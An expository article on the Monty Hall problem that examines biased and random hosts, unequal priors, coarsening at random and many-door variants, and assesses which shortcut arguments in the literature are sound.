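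The plain average is wrong because the open door is evidence about the host. Suppose two hosts share the job equally, and the contestant can't tell them apart. When the contestant picks door 1 and the car is behind it, the first host always opens door 2, so his q is 0, and the second always opens door 3, so his q is 1. Once door 3 has opened, switching wins with probability 1 if the first host opened it and 1/2 if the second did, and the plain average is 3/4.

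Suppose each of them hosts 300 games, with the car behind each door 100 times. The host who prefers door 2 opens door 3 in 100 games, and switching wins all of them. The host who prefers door 3 opens it in 200 games, and switching wins 100. Together they open door 3 in 300 games, and switching wins 200 of those, or 2/3. When door 3 is open, the host is twice as likely to be the one who prefers it, so the plain average was wrong to give the two hosts equal weight.

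The same correction works when q can take any value. A host with preference q opens door 3 with probability (1 + q)/3, and the average of this over a uniform q is 1/2. After door 3 opens, Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the weight on each value of q by (1 + q)/3 ÷ 1/2, which is 2(1 + q)/3. The average becomes:

∫₀¹ 1/(1 + q) × 2(1 + q)/3 dq = ∫₀¹ 2/3 dq = 2/3

The factor 1 + q cancels, so the probability that switching wins depends only on the average value of q before any door opens. If that average is m, the probability is 1/(1 + m). Hogbin notes that any distribution of q with an average of 1/2 gives 2/3.

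The error stood in print for nearly twenty years before two Wikipedia editors, Martin Hogbin and W. Nijdam, corrected it in *Letter to the Editor* (Hogbin and Nijdam, 2010), printed by the journal that had published the original article. Morgan and colleagues acknowledged the mistake that year and, by Hogbin's account, thanked the two editors for correcting it. They also agreed that it was natural to suppose the host chooses completely at random.

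The correction settled the calculation but not the wider dispute, and even Hogbin and Nijdam, who made the correction, still disagreed. In a comment on Hogbin's essay, Nijdam called Hogbin's broader criticism of the 1991 article "useless, pointless, and sometimes erroneous". Nijdam thought the overall chance does not solve a problem in which the contestant is offered the switch only after a door has opened.

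An average of 1/2 suits a contestant who knows nothing of the host's habits and so has no reason to expect one door over the other. Morton supports this choice with a counting argument from the physicist Edwin Jaynes. Over 1,000 matches, there are far more sequences in which the host opens each door 500 times than in which he opens one of them only 400 times. Morton puts the ratio at about 10,000, but the binomial formula he cites gives more than 500 million. The argument adds little with either figure, because probabilities can be inferred from these counts only if every sequence is equally likely, which already assumes that the host favours neither door.

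A contestant who doesn't know q and one who knows that the host tosses a coin agree in the first game they see, but they learn different things from earlier shows. Suppose each has seen one previous match in which the contestant picked door 1, the car was behind it, and the host opened door 3. A contestant who began with every q equally likely now has an average q of 2/3. If the host opens door 3 again after the same first pick, this contestant's chance of winning by switching is 1/(1 + 2/3), or 3/5. For the contestant who knows about the coin, the chance is still 2/3. Hogbin concedes that a player might have studied earlier shows in this way, though he thinks it outside the spirit of a puzzle.

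### When the car is likelier behind one door

Morgan and colleagues described their solution as one that "assumes no additional information", but Gill and Hogbin both point out that it assumes the car is equally likely to be behind each door. Hogbin objects that Morgan and colleagues gave no reason for treating the car's position as random but not the host's choice. One possible reason is that producers who always hid the car in the same place would soon lose a lot of cars. A host who favours one goat door doesn't lose them any extra cars, because only when the car's position is predictable can contestants win more than two games in three by learning his habit.

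Suppose the priors p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the three doors differ. The contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. Multiplying each prior by the likelihood that the host opens door 3 gives p₁ × q for door 1 and p₂ × 1 for door 2. The odds in favour of switching are p₂ : p₁q, the form in which Gnedin (2018) states them, and the chance of winning by switching is p₂/(p₂ + p₁q). Switching is better when p₁q is less than p₂, which is always true if door 2 was more likely than door 1 from the start, but depends on q if door 1 was more likely.

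Fallis and Lewis give an example in which the host chooses evenly but staying can still be right. The priors are 1/3, 2/15 and 8/15 for doors 1, 2 and 3, and the contestant picks door 1. The first pick is right one time in three, as in the ordinary game, but the car is four times as likely to be behind door 3 as behind door 2. In 300 games, the cases divide like this:

| Car behind | Host opens door 2 | Host opens door 3 |
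|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Door 2 | 0 | 40 |
| Door 3 | 160 | 0 |
| Total | 210 | 90 |

When door 3 opens, staying wins 50 of 90 games and switching wins 40, so the contestant should stay. When door 2 opens, switching wins 160 of 210 games. Always switching wins 200 of the 300 games, the same as with equal priors, but a contestant who has picked door 1 can now do better by switching only when door 2 opens, which wins 160 + 50 = 210 games.

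The evidence from opening door 3 still favours door 2 over door 1 by 2 to 1, as in the ordinary game. But door 1 started out two and a half times as likely as door 2, so it remains the likelier of the two. Fallis and Lewis criticise the statisticians Yudi Pawitan and Youngjo Lee for claiming that switching is better whatever the priors are. The philosophers Darren Bradley and Branden Fitelson were more careful, showing only that the evidence favours the offered door over the first pick, provided the host might open either of the other doors when the first pick hides the car.

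The example also contradicts a claim in Rosenhouse's book that the first pick's probability doesn't change when the host shows a goat, even with unequal priors. Here it rises from 1/3 to 5/9 if the host opens door 3 and falls to 5/21 if the host opens door 2. The average of these two values, weighted by how often the host opens each door, is still 1/3.

In Gnedin's example, the car is behind doors 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, and the right decision depends on how biased the host is. Suppose the player picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. Let q again be his chance of opening door 3 in a match. The odds in favour of switching are then 3 to 4q, so switching is better exactly when q is below 3/4. Switching wins with probability 3/5 against a standard host (q = 1/2), but only 3/7 against a host who always opens door 3 when he can (q = 1).

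A preference for door 2 can also make switching the worse choice. If the host opens door 2 and offers door 3, the odds in favour of switching are 2 to 4(1 − q), where q is still his chance of opening door 3 when the car is behind door 1. Switching is then better only if q is above 1/2. Therefore, only if q is between 1/2 and 3/4 should a contestant who picked door 1 switch whichever door the host opens.

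These complications arise because the contestant began with the door most likely to hide the car. Gnedin points out that a contestant who picks door 3, the least likely, and always switches wins with probability 7/9, whatever the host's preference. In Fallis and Lewis's example, a contestant who picks door 2 and always switches wins with probability 13/15, or 260 games out of 300.

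## Which shortcuts to the answer are sound, and when?

Most explanations of the Monty Hall problem avoid Bayes' rule and use a shorter argument. Three are especially common.

- **Crossing out.** The car is not behind the open door, so remove that door and rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1. This was Sachs's reasoning.
- **Keeping the 1/3.** The first pick had a 1/3 chance at the start and still has it, so the other closed door must have the remaining 2/3.
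- **The long-run argument.** Contestants who always switch win two games in three, so a contestant who is offered a switch should take it.

Each shortcut is right for some hosts and wrong for others. The table shows the chance that the car is behind door 1 after the contestant picks that door and the host opens door 3 to reveal a goat. "Unequal Monty" is Fallis and Lewis's name for the game with priors of 1/3, 2/15 and 8/15, in which the host is equally likely to open either of the other doors when both hide goats.

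| Host | Bayes' rule | Crossing out | Keeping the 1/3 | Long-run argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard host | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Random host | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | does not apply |
| Lazy Monty | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Unequal Monty | 5/9 | 5/7 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The long-run argument does not apply to the random host because contestants who always switch don't win two games in three with him.

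### Crossing out the open door

Bayes' rule multiplies each door's prior by the likelihood of the host's action if the car is there, then rescales. Crossing out gives the same result if *the host was equally likely to do what he did wherever the car could still be*, because equal likelihoods cancel and the priors keep their old ratios. If the likelihoods differ, the ratios change and crossing out gives the wrong probabilities. Statisticians call the equal-likelihood condition *coarsening at random*, because the contestant learns a coarse version of the car's position ("door 1 or door 2") instead of the exact door.

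The random host meets the condition, since he opens door 3 half the time whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2. Lazy Monty meets it when he opens door 3, because he always opens that door in both cases. But a host who must show a goat behind an unpicked door cannot meet it for both of the doors he might open if the car could be behind any of the three. To see why, suppose the contestant picks door 1.

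1. If the car is behind door 2, the host must open door 3. For crossing out to be right when door 3 opens, he must also open door 3 with probability 1 in a match.
2. If the car is behind door 3, the host must open door 2. For crossing out to be right when door 2 opens, he must also open door 2 with probability 1 in a match.
3. In a match he opens only one door, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and cannot both be 1.

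With any such host, crossing out gives the wrong answer for at least one of the doors he might open. With Lazy Monty, it is wrong when he opens door 2, because the car is then certain to be behind door 3. With the standard host, it is wrong whichever door he opens. The proof comes from Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* (2003), which gives it for a closely related puzzle about three prisoners.

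Grünwald and Halpern also prove that crossing out is guaranteed to be right, whatever the probabilities, only if the possible reports never overlap. Suppose the contestant asks, "Is the car behind door 3?" and the host truthfully answers no. Yes would have left door 3, while no leaves doors 1 and 2. These don't overlap, so crossing out correctly gives each remaining door a probability of 1/2. If the contestant instead asks the host to name a losing door other than door 1, one answer leaves doors 1 and 2 and the other leaves doors 1 and 3. These overlap at door 1, so if the car is there, the host can give either answer.

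*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which you don't see a die roll, but someone tells you either that it is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}, tossing a coin to choose when both are true. If the die is fair and you hear the first set, the correct probabilities are 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4, because a 1 or 2 always leads to that report, while a 3 or 4 leads to it only half the time. Simply crossing out 5 and 6 would wrongly give each remaining number a probability of 1/4.

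Overlapping reports cause no trouble if they are produced in the right way. In one method that Grünwald and Halpern describe, an experimenter picks a measuring instrument at random, without regard to the state of the world, and reports its reading. The random host does this when he picks a door and opens it, with "car" and "goat" as the two readings. The experimenter may also discard some readings and start again, as long as the chance of doing so is the same in every state of the world. Grünwald and Halpern prove that procedures of this kind produce all cases of coarsening at random and nothing else. The standard host violates the condition on discarding readings, because he acts like a random host who discards any "car" reading and tries the other door. This happens half the time when the contestant's first pick is wrong and never when it is right.

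Statisticians mostly use the condition for incomplete data. If some patients drop out of a drug trial, the results from those who stayed describe everyone only if the drug worked equally well in the dropouts. According to Grünwald and Halpern, Gill and two colleagues proved in 1997 that incomplete data alone can never refute the condition. Likewise, a viewer who recorded which doors a host opened, but never saw where the car was, could not refute it. But if the host always showed a goat, the viewer could maintain that the condition held only by believing that contestants' first picks were always right or always wrong.

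### Naive and sophisticated spaces

Crossing out works for every host if you start from a list of every way the whole game could go, including what the host does. Grünwald and Halpern call this list the *sophisticated space*, and they call the shorter list of places where the car might be the *naive space*. For the standard host and a first pick of door 1, the sophisticated space has four entries.

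| Car behind | Host opens | Probability at the start | Probability after door 3 opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Door 1 | Door 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | 1/3 | 0 |

When door 3 opens, the contestant crosses out the two rows in which door 2 opens and rescales the other two. This gives the right answer because both remaining rows include door 3 opening, so the observation has a likelihood of 1 in each.

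Levy (2007) explains in *Baumann on the Monty Hall problem and single-case probabilities* how the philosopher Terence Horgan argued from the same four cases in 1995. Learning that the car is not behind door 3 removes only the last row. Learning that the host opened door 3 also removes the first row, which contained half of door 1's probability. According to the publisher's summary of his *Essays on Paradoxes*, Horgan's general lesson is that reliably receiving a piece of information can be stronger evidence than the information itself.

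The longer list is useful only with the right probabilities. *What's So Hard about the Monty Hall Problem?* (Alvarado, 2024) lists the possibilities for all three first picks in twelve rows. Switching wins in six and loses in six, but each winning row has probability 1/9 and each losing row only 1/18. In the losing rows the first pick is the car, so the host can open either of the other two doors, which splits one case into two rows. Anyone who treats all twelve rows as equally likely gets the wrong answer, 1/2.

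The contestant has to know the host's rule to fill in those probabilities. The statistician Glenn Shafer argued in 1985 that updating on new information requires a protocol, specified in advance, for what one might learn. Grünwald and Halpern credit Shafer, along with Halpern and Tuttle (1993), with tracing the trouble in these puzzles to the use of the wrong space.

Specifying the protocol first matters because, once door 3 is open, the contestant can describe the news in several true ways. If the description is "door 3 hides a goat", crossing out door 3 gives door 1 a probability of 1/2. If it is "at least one of doors 2 and 3 hides a goat", nothing is ruled out and door 1 stays at 1/3. A contestant who had listed the host's possible actions beforehand would know that both descriptions are incomplete, because they leave out the fact that the host opened door 3.

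Shafer's requirement is easy to meet on a game show, where the host can do only a few things, but it can be hard to meet elsewhere. Grünwald and Halpern point out that people often can't tell what the sophisticated space should contain until after they have received the information, and that the space can become too large to use. But someone who crosses out possibilities without a protocol is still assuming that the way the information arose meets the condition of coarsening at random.

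### Keeping the 1/3

Evidence leaves the probability of a hypothesis unchanged if that evidence is equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false. The first pick therefore keeps its 1/3 probability exactly when *the host was as likely to do what he did if the pick was right as if it was wrong*. Morton's condition is similar but covers only the appearance of a goat, while this one also covers which door the host opened.

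For a host who always shows a goat, the condition is easy to write down. In a match, he opens door 3 with probability q. After a wrong pick, he opens door 3 only if the car is behind door 2, and the probability of that is p₂/(p₂ + p₃). The first pick's probability stays the same when:

q = p₂ ÷ (p₂ + p₃)

If the car is equally likely to be behind doors 2 and 3, q has to be 1/2. The standard host meets this condition, but Lazy Monty, whose q is 1, does not. Unequal Monty's q is also 1/2, but in his game the right-hand side is only 1/5, so seeing door 3 open raises the first pick's chance to 5/9. With the same priors, a host whose q was 1/5 would leave that chance at 1/3 whichever door he opened.

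People who use this shortcut seldom mention any such condition. Some justify it by arguing that the host was not allowed to open the contestant's door, so his action cannot be evidence about what is behind it. Fallis and Lewis find this argument in a video from the philosophy site Wi-Phi, and similar ones from Khan Academy and the mathematics channel Numberphile. The random host is a counterexample. He never opens the contestant's door either, but when he reveals a goat, the chance that the car is behind the contestant's door rises to 1/2.

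Levy's version has the same gap. Levy holds that door 1's probability stays at 1/3 if the host left it closed just because the contestant had picked it. But the random host also leaves door 1 closed for that reason. Levy assumes that the host will show an empty door, but doesn't use that assumption to get from "he left it closed because I picked it" to "I have learned nothing about it."

A better reason is that the contestant already knew the host would reveal a goat. Fallis and Lewis quote versions of this argument from Martin Gardner, the mathematician Keith Devlin and several philosophers. It rightly excludes the random host, who might reveal the car, but it fails to exclude Lazy Monty. The contestant didn't know which door Lazy Monty would open, and his choice is evidence about where the car is. Rosenthal called this argument "shaky" in 2008 but, as Fallis and Lewis note, used it without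 reservation in a 2009 paper.

### The long-run argument and how to repair it

Fallis and Lewis use the example of a boxing champion to show how the long-run argument can fail. He wins nearly all his fights but usually loses when he is ill. Someone betting before his medical examination should back him, but someone who has seen a bad report should not, even though always backing him wins most bets. Similarly, always switching wins two thirds of games with Lazy Monty and Unequal Monty, but a contestant who sees door 3 open has evidence that this is one of the less favourable games.

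The argument is sound if the two unpicked doors are interchangeable, meaning that the car is equally likely to be behind either, and the host is equally likely to open either when the contestant has picked the car. As in Bell's symmetry argument, the number on the open door then gives the contestant no information, so switching has a 2/3 chance of winning whichever door the host opens. The contestant can decide to switch before the host opens a door and has no reason to reconsider afterwards.

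The argument doesn't strictly need interchangeable doors. Switching wins exactly when the first pick is wrong, so its chance of winning stays at 2/3 whenever the first pick's chance stays at 1/3. This happens with the host who opens door 3 in one match out of five, even though his doors are quite different. But to discover this, the contestant has to do the calculation that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

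Bell made essentially the same point as the repaired argument in 1992, and Gill printed a symmetry proof in 2010, although Fallis and Lewis write that they know of nobody else who has explicitly put the argument forward. Gill calls his proof the most elegant one of the result. He learned it from Boris Tsirelson on Wikipedia's discussion pages and also found it in Morgan and colleagues' 1991 rejoinder. The proof helps explain why people disagree about what counts as a full solution. Someone who notices the symmetry at the outset can see that the door number is irrelevant and need not work out a conditional probability.

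### Do the textbooks reason badly?

In a preprint from January 2026, Fallis and Lewis name 26 books, articles, videos and web pages that reach the right answer through what they consider bad reasoning. Besides those already mentioned, the list includes books by the mathematicians Ian Stewart and Béla Bollobás, and the philosopher Roy Sorensen's account of the Monty Hall problem. Fallis and Lewis object that readers who learn these arguments will apply them where they fail. They borrow Sorensen's term "paralemma" for an invalid intermediate step, which may happen to be true. In the standard game, the claim that the first pick stays at 1/3 is a paralemma because it is true but does not follow from the reason given.

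One possible defence is that the arguments are incomplete but not invalid. Authors leave out steps all the time, and a reader of the standard puzzle can take the standard assumptions for granted. Fallis and Lewis consider this defence for the claim that the first pick keeps its 1/3, and give three replies:

- The missing part is very large, and it isn't clear how to supply it without Bayes' theorem or something equivalent.
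- The authors write "so" as if the conclusion followed from the reason they have just given, when it doesn't.
- Even if the authors have checked the missing steps, most of their readers have not, so those readers are not justified in believing the conclusion.

The reply about Bayes' theorem is too strong. The symmetry argument also repairs this shortcut for the standard host, since the first pick's chance of being right must be the same whichever door the host opens, and the two values must average 1/3. The repair takes a sentence or two about the doors being interchangeable. Fallis and Lewis give much the same replies about the long-run argument. But three of the sources they criticise for using it (Hájek and Hitchcock, Huemer, and the site Brilliant) also apply Bayes' theorem in the same works, so their readers get a sound argument as well.

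The reply about readers is harder to answer. A reader who has seen only "you learned nothing about your door" can't tell that it fails for Lazy Monty, and Rosenhouse's mistake about unequal priors shows that even a specialist can apply the idea where it doesn't hold.

Fallis and Lewis would rather teach people to ask which hypothesis made the evidence more likely. If that hypothesis also started out at least as likely as the others, it is now the most likely. With equal priors, this rule is enough to show that switching is better for any value of q below 1, so the contestant doesn't have to know the host's exact preference. The rule doesn't show how much better switching is, and it doesn't settle Unequal Monty, where the evidence is more likely if the car is behind door 2 but door 1 started out more likely to have the car.

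### Does a long-run average apply to a single game?

A separate objection to the long-run argument is that a contestant plays only once. According to Levy, Moser and Mulder argued in *Probability in rational decision-making* (1994) that the case for switching is good for a long series of games, weakens as the series gets shorter, and fails for a single game. They also held that the argument that two closed doors have equal chances works for one game but not for many. Horgan replied in 1995 that the chance in one game cannot differ from the chance over a long run of such games.

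Horgan is right about the positions Moser and Mulder combine. The expected number of wins in a series is the sum of the chances of winning each game. If switching had a 1/2 chance of winning every game, it would win about 500 of 1,000 games, but with the standard host it wins about 667.

Sprenger (2010), in *Probability, rational single-case decisions and the Monty Hall Problem*, points out that Horgan's reply still assumes that probabilities apply to single games. The philosopher Peter Baumann had denied this in 2005 and defended his view against Levy in *Single-Case Probabilities And The Case Of Monty Hall* (2008). Baumann's argument adds a second player. Each player privately picks a door, and the host opens a door that neither has picked, even if it hides the car. If both pick the same door, he behaves like the standard host. If player A picks door 1, player B picks door 2, and the host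 opens door 3 and it is empty, Baumann calculates that each player should give the other closed door a 4/7 chance of hiding the car. Door 2's chance is then 4/7 for A but 3/7 for B, although both have seen the same door opened. Baumann takes this as a sign that the probabilities don't apply to a single game.

Levy answered that each of the two doors has a 1/2 chance of hiding the car. Sprenger replied that neither player knows what the other picked, and counting games shows why this matters. In 900 games where A picks door 1, with the car's location and B's pick spread evenly across the three doors, the host opens door 3 and finds it empty 350 times.

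| Car behind | B also picked door 1 | B picked door 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Door 2 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

A doesn't know which column applies, so for A switching wins 200 games out of 350, or 4/7. An onlooker who knew both picks would use the column for door 2 and get Levy's 1/2. B knows only about B's own pick and gets 4/7 for door 1 in the same way. The players disagree because they have different information, which is Sprenger's diagnosis too. (Sprenger doubts the figure of 4/7 in a footnote, because an empty door is evidence that the players picked alike. The count already allows for that.)

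Sprenger uses the philosopher David Lewis's *Principal Principle* to connect probabilities with single decisions. Under this principle, someone who knows the objective chance of an event should believe in it to the same degree. If a fair mechanism placed the car, the player in a single game should therefore assign each door a probability of 1/3, then use Bayes' rule to update those probabilities when the host opens a door.

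An example that Levy takes from Hilary Putnam, who credits it to Charles Sanders Peirce, shows the problem with denying any link between long-run frequencies and single choices. You may play one of two games, only once. Both have 100 doors, but the first game has one car and the second has 99. If long-run frequencies had no bearing on single choices and nothing else took their place, you would have no reason to prefer the second game.

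An average may still not fit the case at hand, but that depends on which games it covers rather than how many. A contestant who sees Lazy Monty open door 3 has a one-half chance of winning by switching, and would win only about half of 1,000 games that had reached the same point. Fallis and Lewis conclude that long-run frequencies apply to a single choice, provided they come from the right set of games.

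### What a simulation can show

Simulations have persuaded some people when arguments had not. Alvarado recounts that the mathematician Paul Erdős doubted the answer until he saw an empirical demonstration. But a simulation only gives the frequencies for the rule its programmer wrote. When the simulated host is about to expose the car, the programmer can have him open the other door instead, in which case switching wins about 2/3 of the time, or can discard the game, in which case switching wins about 1/2 of the remaining games.

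The programmer also has to decide which games to count. Fallis and Lewis simulated 100,000 games of Unequal Monty with a random first pick. Switching won 66,772 of them and sticking won 33,228, almost the same as in the ordinary puzzle. They then looked only at the 9,875 games in which the contestant picked door 1 and the host opened door 3. Sticking won 5,494 of those and switching won 4,381, so a contestant in that position who switched because of the overall result would have made the wrong choice.

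## What changes with many doors when the host opens several at once?

Suppose there are N doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the rest. The contestant picks a door. In *simultaneous opening*, the host then opens p of the other doors together, revealing p goats, and makes one offer to switch to any door that is still closed. The next section covers a host who opens one door at a time and makes an offer after each. Switching is always better with a standard host, but the gain can be tiny or enormous, depending on how many doors he leaves closed. With other hosts, switching can gain nothing even after 98 of 100 doors have revealed goats.

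### Ferguson's formula

In his second letter of 1975, Selvin gave the general formula for the chance of winning by switching and credited it to a correspondent, D. L. Ferguson:

P(switching to a given closed door wins) = (N − 1) ÷ (N × (N − p − 1))

Staying still wins with probability 1/N, because the host is as likely to open any particular set of p doors when the first pick is right as when it is wrong. The standard host never opens the car's door, so the car is behind one of the other N − p − 1 closed doors with probability (N − 1)/N. Those doors share this probability equally because he chooses at random which goats to reveal.

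With ten doors and one opened, staying wins with probability 0.1 and switching with probability 9/(10 × 8), or 0.1125. The small difference comes from how many doors the host can choose from. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 in 720 games, and the car is behind each door in 72 of them. When the car is behind door 1, the host can open any of nine goat doors, and he opens each of them in 8 games. When the car is behind another door, he has only eight to choose from, and he opens each of them in 9 games. He therefore opens door 2 in 80 games, and the car is behind door 1 in 8 of those and behind each of doors 3 to 10 in 9.

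| Doors | Doors the host opens | Other doors still closed | Staying wins | Switching to one of them wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.1125 |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 98 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| 100 | 50 | 49 | 0.01 | 0.0202 |
| 100 | 98 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If the host opens p of the N doors, switching multiplies the contestant's chance of winning by (N − 1)/(N − p − 1), which is the number of unpicked doors divided by the number of those still closed. With 100 doors, switching about doubles the chance if the host opens 50 and multiplies it by 99 if the host opens 98.

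Depuydt and Gill (2012), in *Higher Variations of the Monty Hall Problem (3.0 and 4.0)*, give the same factor for games with several cars, provided the host reveals only goats. In their example, 12,345,678 of 123,456,789 doors hide cars, and a host who opens 1,234,567 goat doors raises the contestant's chance from about 10% to about 10.1%. They add that if he opened every goat door but one, switching would multiply the chance by 12,345,678. This must be a slip, since a chance of 10% can grow only about tenfold before it reaches certainty. The figure is the denominator of the fraction, and the factor itself is about 10. (The slip is in Depuydt's part of the paper, to which Gill contributed an appendix.)

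With three doors, a host who opens one door also opens all but one of the unpicked doors. With more doors, these are different games. *The Monty Hall problem revisited* (Caamaño-Carrillo and González-Navarrete, 2020) compares them. As the number of doors grows, the chance of winning by switching approaches 1 if the host opens all but one of the unpicked doors, and 0 if he opens only one. With five doors and one opened, the chance is 4/15, less than the 1/3 chance of winning by staying with the first pick in the three-door game.

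Caamaño-Carrillo and González-Navarrete also work out what happens if the contestant tosses a coin to decide whether to switch. When two doors remain closed, this contestant wins half of all games, however many doors there were at the start. With 100 doors, the contestant's first choice has a 0.01 chance of hiding the car and the other closed door has a 0.99 chance, so the coin toss wins with probability 1/2 × 0.01 + 1/2 × 0.99 = 1/2. They suggest that vos Savant's critics reached 1/2 by tacitly assuming a contestant of this kind. That doesn't fit Sachs's argument that the two doors themselves were equally likely to hide the car.

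### A random host who opens 98 doors

A host who opens 98 of the 99 unpicked doors at random exposes the car in 98% of games. In the other 2%, the car is behind the contestant's door or the one door the host leaves closed. The table shows 10,000 games for each host.

| Host | Car behind the first pick | Car behind the other closed door | Host exposes the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard host | 100 | 9,900 | 0 |
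| Random host | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |

If the contestant sees 98 goats, the 9,800 games in which the random host reveals the car are ruled out, and the two closed doors are equally likely to hide it. The same is true for any number of doors when two remain closed. In general, a random host who opens p of N doors avoids the car with probability (N − p)/N, and each closed door then has a 1/(N − p) chance of hiding it.

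Li (2025), in *Understanding the Monty Hall Problem Through a Quantum Measurement Analogy*, derives formulas for informed and random hosts that also cover games with several cars, some of which the host may reveal. The formulas are right, but the explanation is less reliable. Li argues that the first pick keeps its chance with an informed host because that door is "never measured or affected by the host's actions". A random host doesn't affect that door either, yet by Li's own formula its chance rises from 1/100 to 1/2 when he reveals 98 goats. Li also supposes that the informed host forgets what is behind the doors he leaves closed, but a host who remembered would give the contestant the same chances if he followed the same rule.

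In his newspaper column The Straight Dope, Cecil Adams first sided with vos Savant's critics and called her million doors "a bit of pretzel logic". After a reader corrected him, he offered a version with a pack of cards. You draw one card, hoping for the ace of spades. The dealer looks through the other 51 and turns over 50 that are not the ace. The dealer's remaining card is the ace with probability 51/52.

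Adams's dealer looked at the cards before turning them over. Several readers objected that with each wrong card, your card and each card left in the dealer's hand become equally more likely to be the ace, with the chance rising from 1 in 52 to 1 in 51 and eventually to 1 in 2. They would have been right if the dealer had turned over cards without looking and happened to miss the ace.

Adams then gave his readers a problem about a lottery with 10,000 scratch-off tickets and one prize. You hold one ticket, and 9,998 other people have scratched theirs and lost. He asked whether you should pay the remaining ticket holder to trade. He later confirmed that the answer is no, because the losing tickets turned up by chance. The probabilities are the same as in a game with 10,000 doors and a host who has opened 9,998 of them at random.

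### A biased host with 100 doors

Suppose there are 100 doors, the contestant picks door 1, and the host always reveals 98 goats but leaves door 100 closed whenever he can. If the car is behind door 1, he can leave any other door closed, so he chooses door 100. If the car is behind another door, he must leave that door closed. In 100 games with the car behind each door once, he therefore leaves door 100 closed twice, once with the car behind door 1 and once with the car behind door 100. When the contestant sees door 100 closed, switching wins half the time. If the host leaves any other door closed instead, the car must be behind it.

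The three-door formula for a biased host, 1/(1 + q), still applies when the host leaves one other door closed. Here q is the probability that, in a match, he leaves closed the door he now offers. The two closed doors have equal priors, which cancel whether they are 1/3 or 1/100, so the number of doors affects the answer only through q. With 100 doors, a standard host in a match can leave any of 99 doors closed, so q is 1/99 and switching wins with probability 0.99. For the host who favours door 100, q is 1 when he offers that door and 0 when he offers any other.

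The overall chance of winning by switching is 0.99 with this host too. In every 100 games, he leaves door 100 closed in two on average. Switching wins one of those two games and all of the other 98.

Unequal priors can also make staying the better choice, but only in an extreme case. Fallis and Lewis say that if the first pick has a prior of 1/100, the offered door's prior must be less than 1 in 10,000. The exact threshold is 1 in 9,900, because the probability that the first pick is correct and the standard host leaves that particular door closed is 1/100 × 1/99.

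When the host leaves several doors closed, a bias in how he chooses goats can also help the contestant decide which door to take. Suppose there are four doors, the contestant picks door 1, and the host always opens the lowest-numbered goat door available. In 400 games with the car behind each door 100 times, he opens door 2 in 300 games, and each closed door then hides the car in 100 of them. In the other 100 games he opens door 3, so the car must be behind door 2. A contestant who knows the rule can win 200 games. With a standard host, she can win at most 150, and switching to a closed door at random also wins 150 with the biased host. Ferguson's formula therefore gives the overall chance for a random switch with any host who always reveals p goats, but it gives the chance for a *particular* door only if the host chooses his goats at random.

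### Why a million doors persuade people

To help readers see why switching is right, vos Savant (1990) asked them to imagine a million doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who always avoids the prize, opens every other door except number 777,777. She then asked, "You'd switch to that door pretty fast, wouldn't you?" Teachers often use a version with 100 doors. In Scientific American's *See Why Everyone Gets the Monty Hall Puzzle Wrong*, Jason Rosenhouse says that people usually accept the answer once they hear this kind of example, but that it "doesn't quite get at the mathematical issue". Allison Parshall, who wrote the article, accepted the answer only reluctantly and still felt drawn to 50:50.

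Part of the example's force probably comes from what the goats reveal about the host. Consider a contestant who starts out thinking that a standard host and a random host are equally likely. With three doors, the standard host is certain to reveal a goat and the random host does so with probability 2/3. After a goat appears, the probability that the host is standard is:

1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 0.6

Switching then wins with probability 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.6. With 100 doors and 98 goats, the random host's likelihood is only 0.02, so the probability of a standard host rises to 1/1.02, or about 0.98. Switching wins with probability 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.5, which is also about 0.98. (The two figures agree because the contestant started at 50:50. They differ for other priors.)

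Even a contestant who is almost sure that the host opens doors at random will change their mind if there are enough doors. The table compares the 50:50 contestant with one who gives the standard host a prior probability of only 1%. In each game the host leaves one other door closed and reveals only goats.

| Doors | Prior for standard host | Posterior for standard host | Switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|
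| 3 | 50% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.999998 | 0.999998 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.015 | 0.502 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.9998 | 0.9999 |

The strength of this evidence depends on the fraction of doors still closed rather than the number of goats revealed. A random host who opens 500,000 of a million doors has an even chance of missing the car. Seeing 500,000 goats is therefore only slightly better evidence of a careful host than seeing the single goat in the three-door game, which a random host reveals two times in three. The evidence becomes strong when the host has opened almost every door without exposing the car.

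A reader who overlooks vos Savant's remark that the host always avoids the prize is therefore likely to infer this from the story. With three doors, a single goat is only weak evidence that the host is avoiding the prize, and it would not surprise a reader who pictures him opening a door at random. This may be why someone can accept the answer for a million doors and go back to 50:50 for three. A later section describes experiments on whether people do better with more doors.

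With a standard host, switching is better whether he opens one door or all but two, but the gain differs greatly in size. If he opened one door out of a million, just as the original host opens one, switching would raise the contestant's chance by about one part in a million. A sceptic could fairly complain that vos Savant enlarged the game in the way that makes switching look better. However, her version leaves two doors closed, which is closer to the choice that the original contestant faces.

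A more serious objection, raised by Fallis and Lewis, is that the reasoning given with the example typically relies on the shortcut of keeping the first pick's chance fixed, and adding doors does not make that shortcut valid. *Modeling the Monty Hall Decision Problem with Reaction Kinetics* (2025), for example, uses the shortcut for three doors and then turns to a million doors for further illustration.

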